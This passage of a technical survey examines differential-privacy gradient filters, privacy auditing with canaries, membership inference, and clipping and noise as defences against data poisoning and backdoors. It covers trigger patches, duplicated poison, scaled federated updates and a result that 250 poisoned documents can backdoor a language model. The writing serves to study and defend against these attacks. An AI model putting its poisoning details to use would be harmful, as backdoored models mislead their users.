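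Adding an example with gradient (0, 4) raises the vertical total to 21, so the main direction becomes vertical and the scores become 0, 0, 2, 1 and 4. The filter now removes the new example and (0, 2), and keeps (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, −1). The datasets differed in one example before filtering but differ in three afterwards, so the sum of clipped gradients can differ by up to 3C instead of C. In a step that uses every example, the Rényi loss grows with the square of this difference, so it could be nine times as large.

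Debenedetti and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in FoolsGold, a poisoning defence for federated learning that reduces the influence of users whose updates resemble each other. The attacker joins with data similar to a target's. If the target is taking part, FoolsGold suppresses both users and the model doesn't learn the attacker's data; otherwise the model learns it. In a test on face images, the attack was 85% accurate at determining whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that did not use the defence.

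A trainer who wants to use batch statistics could account for the extra privacy loss. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, derive bounds that depend on how many examples a single change can affect and how far it can move each one. They count a deleted example as having moved a distance of 1, for inputs with a norm of at most 1. The extra privacy loss would therefore be large for a filter that can swap many examples at once. The trainer could also compute the principal component privately, but the data needed grows with the dimension, which for gradients is the number of parameters.

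### Why the order of examples must not matter

The filter replaces a dropped example's gradient with zero, so the example becomes a blank placeholder. Changing one example can change which example is dropped. Modi and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets whose scores are (1, 2) and (3, 2), which differ only in their first example. Dropping the highest score leaves (1, blank) and (blank, 2), which differ in both positions. If order doesn't matter, each dataset contains a blank and one other example, so they still differ in only one example.

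The order of examples does not matter in DP-SGD because every example has the same chance of entering each batch. Shuffling the dataset after each round of filtering would not change the distribution of trained models, so the proof can assume a shuffle that lines up the blanks. The argument also applies to training that reshuffles the data every epoch and goes through it in batches.

This argument doesn't cover DP-FTRL, an alternative to DP-SGD that uses noise correlated across steps instead of relying on random sampling. DP-FTRL's privacy analysis depends on when each example contributes, so datasets that differ in two positions may differ at two points in training. Modi and colleagues leave a filter for such algorithms as an open problem.

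### Scores left over from earlier models

The pseudocode does not exactly fit the composition lemma. The lemma treats the filter as a function of the dataset and the released models, but the trainer updates an example's score only when the example enters a batch. The ranking therefore also depends on which examples entered which batches, which DP-SGD keeps secret. The proof relies on this secrecy to reduce the privacy loss from each step, which scales with the square of the sampling rate according to *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019).

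A filter that uses secret information can weaken the privacy guarantee. For example, if it ranked examples using the sum of gradients before the trainer added noise, its choices could reveal what the noise was supposed to hide. Old scores appear harmless, however. The published proof does not cover them, but the following extension seems to.

1. Suppose one run has an extra example, and call the examples that both runs still use "shared". After filtering, the shared examples are the previous ones minus their own k highest scorers. The run with the extra example has at most one more, either the extra example itself or one that it displaced.
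2. Imagine that the trainer also publishes which shared examples entered each batch. This can only reveal more, so any bound that holds here also holds for the real procedure. The old scores of the shared examples now depend only on their own data and published information, so they are the same in both runs.
3. The unshared example's identity and score may still depend on secret draws. Whichever example it is, its clipped gradient has a norm of at most C, and it enters the next batch independently with the usual probability. The usual one-step bound ρ therefore holds in every case.
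4. An observer doesn't know which case applies, so the next model's distribution is a weighted mixture of all of them. Mixing can't increase the Rényi divergence beyond its largest value in any single case, and the loss stays within ρ per step.

The last point uses a property called quasi-convexity. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) states it for any number of cases with weights wᵢ:

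D_α(Σ wᵢPᵢ ‖ Σ wᵢQᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ D_α(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ)

The weights must be the same on both sides. This condition holds here because the run without the extra example has the same distribution in every case, so Qᵢ doesn't depend on i.

The argument relies on each example entering a batch independently, so fixed-size shuffled batches would need a separate argument. It also requires a rule for breaking ties that doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset. Ties are common early on because every example starts with a score of zero.

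Scoring every remaining example with the current model just before filtering would meet the lemma's condition more directly, because the filter would then depend only on the data and the released models. The ranking would also no longer mix scores from different stages of training. But if the trainer filtered after every epoch, it would have to compute about twice as many per-example gradients. Scores that need only the model's predictions, such as the margin, would add less work.

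### A separate privacy budget for each example

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, also drop examples during private training, but to make better use of a fixed privacy budget. Standard accounting assumes that every gradient has the maximum norm C at every step. Many gradients are much smaller, so their examples lose less privacy than this worst-case bound allows.

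One filtered version of gradient descent uses the whole dataset at each step and gives every example a budget B for the sum of its squared clipped gradient norms. If an example has used S of its budget, the trainer clips its next gradient to a norm of at most min(C, √(B − S)). Once S reaches B, the example contributes nothing more. If the noise added to the gradient sum has standard deviation σC, the total Rényi loss is at most αB/(2σ²C²), regardless of the number of steps.

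With C = 1 and B = 100, an example whose gradient always reaches the clipping bound drops out after 100 steps, while one with a gradient norm of 0.5 lasts for 400. Large-gradient examples leave first, as in Modi and colleagues' filter, but this gives a canary no extra protection. Ordinary private gradient descent with the same guarantee would stop after 100 steps, so a canary with the maximum norm contributes just as much under either method. Filtering lets training continue on the other examples.

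The gains are small if the trainer has already tuned the clipping bound. On MNIST, individual budgets raised Feldman and Zrnic's accuracy from 93.29% to 93.64% at ε = 0.3 and made no difference at ε = 1. When they set the clipping bound 50% too high at ε = 0.3, individual budgets raised accuracy from 84.47% to 92.25%. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) found a likely reason. Most examples had nearly used up their budgets by the time filtering began if the clipping bound was the best one, but most still had plenty left if it was five times as large.

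The filter keeps or drops each example based only on that example's own budget and the released models, so dropping one example doesn't prevent another from being dropped. Given the earlier outputs, the next training step is the same as if the dropped example had never been in the dataset. The dropped example's privacy loss therefore stops growing, which a filter that ranks examples can't guarantee.

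Individual budgets are harder to use with random batches. Feldman and Zrnic point out that to benefit from individual accounting, the trainer would need the gradient of every example at every step, including examples outside the batch. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) extends the method to sampled batches, but with an approximate guarantee.

An example's remaining privacy budget is private because it depends on that example's data. Feldman and Zrnic say that the trainer can disclose it to the person concerned but can't safely publish it. Similarly, Modi and colleagues' guarantee covers the released models, but publishing their filter's scores or the list of dropped examples could reveal who was in the dataset.

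## What filtering does to genuine examples

A gradient filter that catches a canary also discards many genuine examples. These tend to come from small or unusual groups, whose data the model predicts poorly and is more likely to memorise. Filtering can make those people's data harder to detect in the model, but it can also make the model less accurate for others like them.

### How many removed examples are canaries

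The filter that Modi and colleagues built into DP-SGD removed 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With one canary in the data, the filter's recall (the share of canaries it caught) could be 100%, but its precision (the share of removed images that were canaries) was at most 0.02%.

The filter can therefore remove a canary without identifying it, because almost all the images it discards are genuine photographs. The order of removal helps a little. A canary dropped in the first round is one of only 50 images, which is still a precision of just 2%. An image picked at random from those discarded would have an even chance of being the canary only if the filter stopped after removing two images, one of them the canary.

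Precision is higher when the training data contains more canaries. In the one-run audit with 500 mislabelled images, the filter removed about 75% of the canaries. If all 500 were in the training data, about 375 of the 5,000 removed images were canaries, a precision of about 7.5%. The true figure is probably lower, because this kind of audit trains on only a random subset of the canaries. With 250 of them in the data, the same recall gives a precision of about 3.8%.

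Removing 5,000 images at random would catch about 10% of the canaries, and ranking by gradient caught 7.5 times as many. That may be enough for a trainer who only wants to limit what the model memorises, but not for accusing contributors of planting data, since more than nine in ten of those accused would be innocent.

### A test with unequal groups

Modi and colleagues tested whether the filter removes a larger share of some groups than others on ColoredMNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with two classes, even and odd. Most even digits are red and most odd digits are blue, so blue even digits and red odd digits are the minorities. The table gives the percentage of each group that the filter removed as the majority colour became less dominant.

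| Majority share of each class | Red evens (majority) | Blue evens (minority) | Red odds (minority) | Blue odds (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 27.6% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| 85% | 0.6% | 7.9% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

When 99.5% of the digits are red evens or blue odds, a model that uses only colour is right 99.5% of the time. It gets the blue evens and red odds wrong, so their gradients are large, and the filter eventually removed all of them. Colour then predicted the label perfectly in the remaining data, so no example could correct the model's reliance on colour.

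Accuracy also fell more for the minority groups. Modi and colleagues describe the effect as mild when the minority is large enough or the filter removes few examples. The removal rates in the table do fall as the minority grows, but mainly because the filter spreads a fixed number of removals over a larger group. MNIST has about 29,500 even digits, and the rates imply that the filter removed about 500 of them in each version of the test. With a 95% majority, it removed about 410 of roughly 1,480 blue even digits. With a 75% majority, there were five times as many blue even digits, roughly 7,400, and the filter removed about 320, only about a fifth fewer than before.

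The filter also removed a smaller share of the data in this test than in the main experiments. With two classes instead of ten, it dropped about 1,000 images in total, or 1.7%, compared with 8.3% of ordinary MNIST.

Ranking examples within each class doesn't protect these minorities, because colour is not part of the label. A trainer who knew each digit's colour could rank within each combination of colour and label, but removing equal numbers from every group would be worse for the smallest ones.

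### Whether the removed examples were more exposed

Modi and colleagues argue that some of this bias is unavoidable because models memorise minority examples more, so any method that lowers the audited privacy loss has to act on them. To support this, they audited ColoredMNIST without the filter, at a 75% majority. The audited loss was 1.145 for a canary from a minority group and 0.043 for one from a majority group.

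If that difference is real, the filter removes the people who would gain the most privacy from being left out. But each figure comes from a single canary and depends on the two statistical shortcuts described earlier. Both estimates are zero when the auditor chooses the threshold on separate models.

Better evidence comes from *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022). Like Feldman and Zrnic, Yu and colleagues calculate privacy losses from each example's own clipped gradient norm, but they leave every example in training. They add up an example's losses over the run and convert the total into an ε for that example.

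Computing every example's gradient at every step would be too slow, so the researchers updated the gradient norms about three times per epoch. When they compared such estimates with exact values for 1,000 examples, the correlation was above 0.99.

On CIFAR-10, the individual values of ε ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the images reached the worst case. On MNIST, which is easier, only about 3% did. Examples with a higher final loss generally had a higher ε, and the correlation between ε and the logarithm of the loss was above 0.9 on every dataset.

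The same pattern held for groups. Cats, the CIFAR-10 class with the lowest test accuracy, had an average ε 44.2% higher than automobiles, the class with the highest. Yu and colleagues also trained a model to predict gender on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, and compared the dataset's four racial categories. The average ε was 35.1% higher for the Asian category, which had the lowest accuracy, than for the Indian category, which had the highest. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so the gap between cats and automobiles arises because some groups are harder to learn, not because they are rarer.

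An individual ε is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that anyone's data leaked. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran membership inference attacks and found that the groups with higher ε values were easier to attack. This suggests that examples with large gradients are more exposed, though Yu and colleagues measured L2 norms and the filter uses the L-infinity norm by default.

It also makes unfairness harder to fix. Giving poorly served examples more weight is a common way to raise accuracy for their group, but Yu and colleagues point out that this would widen the gap in privacy. Filtering lowers both the group's exposure and its accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the affected groups, which could improve both privacy and accuracy.

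### What DP-SGD already does to small groups

Some of the harm to minorities comes from DP-SGD itself. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups and groups with relatively complex data. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) made the digit 8 rare in MNIST. The average gradient norm for 8s rose above 100, and the model trained with DP-SGD recognised them poorly.

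Clipping helps explain this. With a bound of C = 1, a gradient of norm 100 keeps only 1% of its length, so the examples that would change the model most lose most of their influence, and a filter then removes the rest. However, the same paper found that on two census datasets, private training did not always reduce accuracy more for the minority group.

### Why rare examples can be worth memorising

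Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why a model may need examples like these. By Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training on data that includes the example, but would be unlikely to predict it after training on the same data without it.

Many datasets have a "long tail" of rare kinds of example, some of which appear only once in the training data. The learner can't tell whether such an example is a fluke or the only one it has of a kind that will turn up again. Memorising a fluke does little harm, while memorising a genuine example helps with every later case of the same kind. Feldman proves that on long-tailed data, a learner may have to memorise the labels of these rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

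Suppose that 1,000 of a dataset's 50,000 images are each the only example of its kind, and that each kind makes up one in 50,000 of the images the model will see later. Removing one of these images would hardly affect accuracy, but removing all 1,000 could lower it by up to two percentage points, all on unusual images. In most of the settings that Modi and colleagues tested, overall accuracy fell by less than 1.4 points, but accuracy on rare images could have fallen much more.

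The rest of the training data doesn't help the model predict a lone example, so the prediction error stays high and the gradient stays large until the model has learned that particular example. For the same reason, the example is worth memorising and is vulnerable to membership inference, since the model behaves differently on it depending on whether it was in the training data.

It's still unclear how much of the theory carries over to ordinary datasets, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out. The survey adds that memorising wrong labels can make a model worse if there are many of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

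### Removing outliers on purpose

Some examples with unusual gradients are worth removing because their labels are wrong. Chhabra and colleagues deliberately remove examples with unusual gradients in their outlier gradient analysis. Influence functions estimate how each training example affects the loss on a fixed set of data, and only the example's own gradient differs between these estimates. Chhabra and colleagues therefore reason that this gradient determines whether an example helps or harms.

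They also assume that most examples help a trained model and only a small minority harm it. Harmful examples should then show up as outliers among the gradients. Looking for outliers saves the trainer from inverting a very large matrix, the step of an influence calculation that requires the most computation.

An outlier isn't necessarily harmful, because useful examples can be rare too. Two gradients of equal length that point in opposite directions can be equally far from the rest, but their estimated influences have opposite signs, so removing one example should improve the model and removing the other should make it worse.

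The half-moons experiment could not reveal this problem. All the points that Chhabra and colleagues deliberately made unusual were mislabelled, so there was no small group of correctly labelled points for the method to remove by mistake. The mislabelled points also made up 8% of the training data. When errors are that common, a filter can remove many examples and still be right fairly often, but not when it is looking for one canary among 50,000 images.

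Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found two kinds of outlier among the real CIFAR-10 photographs that were easiest to detect by membership inference. Some had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck". Others were correctly labelled but atypical, such as a boat on land or an aeroplane without visible wings.

The gradient norm may not distinguish an unusual but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one. Suppose a three-class model gives "truck" a probability of 98% and "ship" 1% for a photograph of a boat on land, which is correctly labelled "ship". The prediction error ‖p − y‖ is 1.39. It would be the same for an ordinary photograph of a truck mislabelled "ship" if the model made the same prediction. If the feature norms were also equal, the two photographs would have the same last-layer gradient norm, and a person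 would have to look at them to know which one to keep.

### The privacy onion effect

Removing the most exposed examples can make others easier to detect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* by removing 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, the same number that Modi and colleagues' filter drops.

Carlini and colleagues used LiRA, a membership inference attack that trains many models with and without the target example. It fits a normal curve to the scores from each group and checks which curve better matches the score from the model under attack. They used 200,000 models to estimate how exposed each image was, then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the rest.

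At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of the training images. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 least exposed images, so removing the others should have reduced its overall success rate by a factor of 15. But after the model was retrained on only those 45,000 images, the attack identified 0.6% of them. Removing the most exposed images had made others more exposed, like peeling a layer off an onion, which gives the effect its name.

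Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. When they measured exposure again with separate models, they identified almost the same 5,000 images, so noise was not the cause. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause either. Removing the most exposed images 100 at a time and remeasuring after each round gave nearly the same result as removing them all at once.

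The effect was local. For ten images that had become much more exposed, removing all 5,000 images had raised the attack's average advantage over guessing from 0.42 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing only the 25 images that most affected each of the ten raised it by 0.22, more than half as much. For ten randomly chosen images, removing 25 others raised the average advantage by only 0.08.

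A likely reason is that similar unusual images can partly substitute for one another. If the data contains two photographs of boats on land, a model trained without one can still learn something about it from the other. Once the second photograph is gone, adding or removing the first makes a bigger difference.

An artificial canary may not protect other images in this way. Carlini and colleagues replaced the 5,000 removed images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. The 45,000 original images stayed about as exposed as before, apparently because the new images, which were extreme outliers, were too different from them. Removing a blank image is therefore unlikely to expose other images. The filter also removes thousands of genuine images, and this is the greater risk because some of them resemble the images that stay.

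These models were trained without differential privacy, so the effect could be smaller under DP-SGD, where the theoretical bound still applies to every remaining example. But most of the filter experiments used a bound of ε = 10, which is loose enough that some people could still become more exposed.

### Modi and colleagues' test for the onion effect

Modi and colleagues looked for this effect in their own method. They trained 1,000 models on MNIST with DP-SGD, half of them with a blank canary, and recorded the loss on every training image. They calculated an audited loss for each genuine image from its losses in the filtered models, and none exceeded the canary's audited loss without the filter. When they chose thresholds on separate models, the audited loss for the worst genuine image was zero after filtering.

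Every model's training set started with the same genuine images, and only the canary's membership varied. A difference in the loss on a handwritten 7 could therefore help the auditor guess whether the blank canary had been present, but not whether the 7 had been. To measure how exposed the 7 was, the auditor would need models trained without it, as in Carlini and colleagues' experiment.

The comparison is also too lenient. The canary's audited loss without the filter was around 4 in the 1,000-model audit that used both shortcuts. The filter could raise a genuine image's audited loss from 0 to 3, and the image would still pass. A test for the onion effect would compare each image's exposure after filtering with its exposure before.

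The result shows that the losses on genuine images reveal little about whether the blank canary was present, but it doesn't settle whether filtering exposes other people.

### Why averages mislead

Even with the right models, an average over the dataset can hide serious leaks. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes 1 if one particular person's record is in the data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, while everyone else has complete privacy. The defence looks almost perfect on average, because over a dataset of 50,000 people an attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points.

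They found a milder version of the same problem in ordinary models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of CIFAR-10 images on average. They then used 20,000 models to measure how often LiRA identified each image, and it identified the most vulnerable one 99.9% of the time.

Training 20,000 models for every evaluation is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues recommend canaries that stand in for the most vulnerable genuine examples. With 500 mislabelled images and only 64 models, they got close to the result for the most vulnerable image. Using the 500 most vulnerable genuine images gave only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

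The right canary depends on the defence. Mislabelled images work well for auditing ordinary supervised training, but an encoder that learns from unlabelled images never uses the wrong labels, so Aerni and colleagues audited that kind of training with images from another dataset. Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data and teaches a final model to imitate them. For each training image, the final model learns only from models that were not trained on that image. LiRA identified 13.8% of ordinary mislabelled canaries in SELENA models, but 52.7% when the dataset could also contain a duplicate of each canary. The rate rose because the wrong label reached the final model through the duplicate.

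The same reasoning applies to a gradient filter. Mislabelled images are good stand-ins for the most vulnerable people as long as they stay in the training data. If the filter removes them, the auditor learns nothing about whoever is now most vulnerable. A better canary for this defence would resemble a genuine example that the filter tends to keep.

### The comparison with HAMP

One of the defences that Aerni and colleagues defeated was HAMP, which is designed to hide how confident a model is. During training, HAMP discourages confident predictions. When someone queries the trained model, HAMP replaces the real confidence scores with scores the model gave to random noise, rearranged to keep the classes in the same order.

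This hides the scores that LiRA relies on, but the predicted label remains visible. Aerni and colleagues therefore used a "label-only" attack. The attacker queries the model on 18 versions of an image, made by flipping it and shifting it by a few pixels, and records which ones it classifies correctly. A simple classifier then guesses from those 18 results whether the image was in the training data. A model that has memorised a wrong label tends to give that label for the altered versions too.

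Modi and colleagues reproduced the attack with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 28.5% of the canaries in models protected by HAMP and 0.95% in models trained with their filter. They attribute the difference to the filter removing canaries before the model memorises them, whereas HAMP lets the model memorise them and then hides some of the evidence.

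That explanation is plausible, and a thirtyfold difference is unlikely to be chance. But 0.95% is still over nine times the false positive rate. If each canary was in half of the models, as in Aerni and colleagues' design, the attacker had 16,000 chances each to identify a canary that was present and to raise a false alarm. The attacker would have made about 152 correct identifications and 16 false ones, so about nine in ten of the canaries it named would have been in the data. A few canaries apparently still leaked badly, perhaps because the filter missed them or caught them too late.

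The attack was also designed for HAMP. Filtering doesn't hide the model's confidence scores, so an attacker has no reason to ignore them. A version of LiRA that used the full scores would probably do better. Aerni and colleagues' own rule is to test each defence with the strongest attack available against it.

Neither defence used differential privacy, so the comparison provides no evidence about DP-SGD with a filter. Modi and colleagues also trained the filtered models without the momentum and weight decay that HAMP used. They don't report the filtered models' accuracy in this test.

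Aerni and colleagues found that HAMP leaked ten times as much as a DP-SGD model with slightly higher accuracy. That model's theoretical ε was over 3,000, far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee, but clipping and a little noise still protected the canaries better than HAMP did.

### What an audit measures once its canaries are gone

If a filter deleted only all-black images, an audit with an all-black canary would give an audited privacy loss of zero, even though the filter did nothing to protect any real person. This is the reverse of "name and shame", because the only example protected is the one the auditor checks.

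A gradient filter is less extreme because it also removes genuine examples, which then have less effect on the model. But its audit results can be misread in the same way. Suppose an attack identifies 60% of canaries in an unfiltered model. If a filter removes three-quarters of the canaries before the model learns from them, and the attack still identifies 60% of the rest, the overall rate falls to 15%. The audit shows a fourfold improvement even if every genuine example that stays in training is as exposed as before.

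An audit of a filtered model therefore mostly measures how reliably the filter catches that type of canary. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, argues that audits in general measure what leaks from a model and not everything it has memorised, so they tend to find only the memorised examples that leak most easily.

An auditor could learn more by varying which of the genuine examples that the filter usually keeps are in the training data. Following Aerni and colleagues' design, the auditor would train 64 models with the filter and 64 without, including each of 500 such examples in a random half of each set. If the attack did better on the filtered models, filtering would have increased the exposure of people it was meant to protect. The auditor should choose examples that rank just below the ones the filter removes, because Carlini and colleagues found the largest increases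 in exposure in the layer just beneath the one they had removed.

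## Clipping large gradients as a defence against poisoning

Most of the examples a gradient filter discards are genuine. A trainer can instead keep every example and limit how far each one can move the model. DP-SGD does this by clipping gradients, so several groups have tested it as a defence against poisoning.

### What clipping does to a batch

Suppose a batch contains 99 gradients of norm 1 and one of norm 50. The large gradient accounts for about a third of the total norm of 149. Clipping at C = 1 shrinks it to norm 1, so it then accounts for one hundredth of the total. If the other gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum has a norm of only about 10. The large gradient is five times as long as that sum before clipping and a tenth as long afterwards.

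The large gradient's share of the summed norms depends on the bound C. At C = 10, its share is 9%. At C = 0.1, clipping shrinks all 100 gradients to the same length, so its share is 1%, as it was at C = 1.

Clipping does not reduce the contribution of poisoned gradients of ordinary size. Ten gradients of norm 1 that point in the same direction sum to a norm of 10, about as much as 90 in unrelated directions, so an attacker can get around the limit with many poisoned examples whose small gradients point the same way.

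### Gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, argued that poisoning attacks of all kinds produce gradients that are larger than clean ones and point in different directions. A defence that reduced both differences, which they called gradient shaping, might therefore work even if the defender didn't know which attack was used.

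They measured the differences on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. In one test, they overlaid coats on 100 pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and trained a linear classifier to separate dresses from coats. The poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones throughout training and pointed partly against them. The ratio of poisoned to clean gradient size was higher when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because its clean gradients were small by then.

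In another test, they planted a backdoor by adding a white square to 1% of the images and labelling them "coat". The poisoned images' gradients were also much larger at first, but the difference shrank as the network learned the trigger.

The ratios may exaggerate how much individual gradients differ in size, because Hong and colleagues averaged each group's gradients over an epoch before comparing them. Averaging largely cancels clean gradients that point in unrelated directions but not poisoned gradients that share a direction, so the ratio could be high even if every gradient were the same size.

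### Where the defence worked and failed

Hong and colleagues then trained models with DP-SGD, or its equivalent for the Adam optimiser, and varied the clipping bound and the noise separately. They tested two untargeted attacks on the dress-and-coat classifier, adding up to 40 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones.

The first attack flipped labels at random. At the highest dose, it reduced accuracy by 2.8% of its original value, and clipping gradients at 4 reduced this drop to 1.1%. The ratio of poisoned to clean gradient norms fell only from 2.53 to 2.22. Adding noise made the result worse.

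The second attack, by Steinhardt and colleagues, was stronger and reduced accuracy by 17.8%. No clipping bound helped, and a bound of 2 increased the accuracy loss to 21.7%. With clipping at 4, the ratio of norms rose from 2.50 to 3.65. The 4,320 poisoned images were copies of just three pictures, one repeated 3,970 times. Identical images have identical gradients, which add up without cancelling however tightly the trainer clips each one. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and removing duplicates would probably stop it.

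DP-SGD did better against a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example with a correct label. On a linear model of Purchase-100 shopping records, the attack succeeded against 46.6% of targets without a defence and 9.3% with clipping at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the same bound lowered the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting that included noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss.

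In one Purchase-100 example, the attack worked under ordinary training but failed under DP-SGD, and the average ratio of norms fell from 7.46 to 1.14. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that DP-SGD works by shrinking an oversized gradient.

When the attacker could add more examples, clipping alone no longer stopped the attack. The attack still succeeded against at least 94.7% of targets at every clipping bound, although tightening the bound from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding enough noise lowered the success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

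### The guarantee against several poisoned examples

Many of these settings had little or no noise and therefore no meaningful privacy guarantee. With enough noise, differential privacy provably limits the effect of poisoning, because no single example, poisoned or not, can have much influence on the algorithm's output.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this limit to k poisoned examples. Start with a clean dataset D₀ and add the poison one example at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Each step can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), so if δ is zero,

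Pr[A(D_k) ∈ E] ≤ exp(kε) · Pr[A(D₀) ∈ E]

At ε = 0.5, the factor is 1.65 for one poisoned example and about 148 for ten. If clean training had a 0.1% chance of producing a model that does what the attacker wants, one poisoned example could raise that chance to at most 0.165%, and ten could raise it to at most 14.8%. The limit exceeds 100%, and so rules nothing out, with 14 poisoned examples at ε = 0.5 or with just one at ε = 8.

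Ma and colleagues also use the bound to calculate the minimum number of examples an attacker must poison. If a non-negative score measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal, the attacker needs at least log(τ)/ε poisoned examples to divide the score's expected value by τ. At ε = 0.5, reducing the expected score to a hundredth takes at least ten examples.

DP-SGD has a nonzero δ, which weakens the guarantee further. For k examples, δ grows by a factor of (exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1), which is 227 for ten examples at ε = 0.5.

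The bound depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, so a larger dataset doesn't improve it at a fixed ε. The success of real attacks on language models also seems to depend on the number of poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on poisoned data, changing the amount of clean data made little difference. In their pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed. Keeping the factor at 148 against that many would require an ε of 0.02, far below the values trainers normally use.

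### What clipping does and what noise does

Clipping caps the length of each gradient without changing its direction. Noise randomly changes the direction of the whole update, and the guarantee requires both clipping and noise.

Suppose a batch contains k poisoned gradients that share a direction and all reach the clipping bound C. Together they add kC to the summed gradient in that direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of σC, so their contribution is k/σ times the noise's standard deviation for any value of C. Lowering C therefore weakens large poisoned gradients relative to small genuine ones, but not relative to the noise.

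Noise also becomes less effective over many steps, because it partly cancels out while a steady push accumulates. With one poisoned gradient per batch and σ = 5, the noise in a single step is five times as large as the push. If the poisoned gradient keeps its size and direction, after 400 steps the pushes add up to 400C and the noise to only about 100C. Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation for why several poisoned examples can overcome the noise. They also note that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, although gradients shrink as the model learns. Noise that shrank with the gradients might do less damage, but the privacy guarantee would be lost.

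Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tried to separate the effects of clipping and noise on a CIFAR-10 backdoor. They put a 4×4-pixel patch on half the images in one class, changed the labels, and trained the last layers of a pretrained network. With the clipping bound fixed, more noise lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. With the noise multiplier σ fixed, changing the clipping bound had no consistent effect, and the results varied with the optimiser and learning rate.

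The second experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because the noise has standard deviation σC and so grows with the clipping bound C. If nearly every gradient exceeds the bound, doubling C doubles the whole update, which in plain gradient descent is the same as doubling the learning rate. This may explain why the learning rate mattered so much.

Razmi and colleagues got their best DP-SGD results against weaker attacks. When they poisoned only 10% of the class, or about 500 images, DP-SGD with ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%. Accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. The formal bound for 500 examples at ε = 2 is a factor of exp(1000), so it can't explain this protection. The result is compatible with Jagielski and Oprea's 2021 argument that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from training settings other than the noise.

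### Bounding whole clients in federated learning

In federated learning, a malicious user can send the server any update without poisoning any data. The server can defend against this by clipping each client's entire update, treating each client as one unit regardless of how many examples it holds.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 users. The server picked 30 clients per round, one of them malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain users' 7s as 1s. Averaging over 30 clients would shrink the attacker's change to a thirtieth, so the attacker multiplied it by about 30 before sending it, which made the update conspicuously large.

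In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 therefore left nearly all of them unchanged, but it limited the attacker's effect on the shared model to a norm of 0.1 per round. The attacker knew the bound and trained within it, but the attack still largely failed, and the main task lost almost no accuracy. A bound of 5 was too loose to stop the attack by itself, but adding a little noise helped.

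Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the test with 2,400 clients and a one-pixel trigger.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm bound of 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Norm bound of 5, small noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Norm bound of 3 | 7% | about 90% |
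| Differential privacy at the server, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than norm bounds, but their main comparison uses the bound of 5. Compared with the bound of 3, differential privacy lowered the backdoor's success by only one more percentage point and reduced accuracy by about 12 points. Its main advantage is that it also protects privacy.

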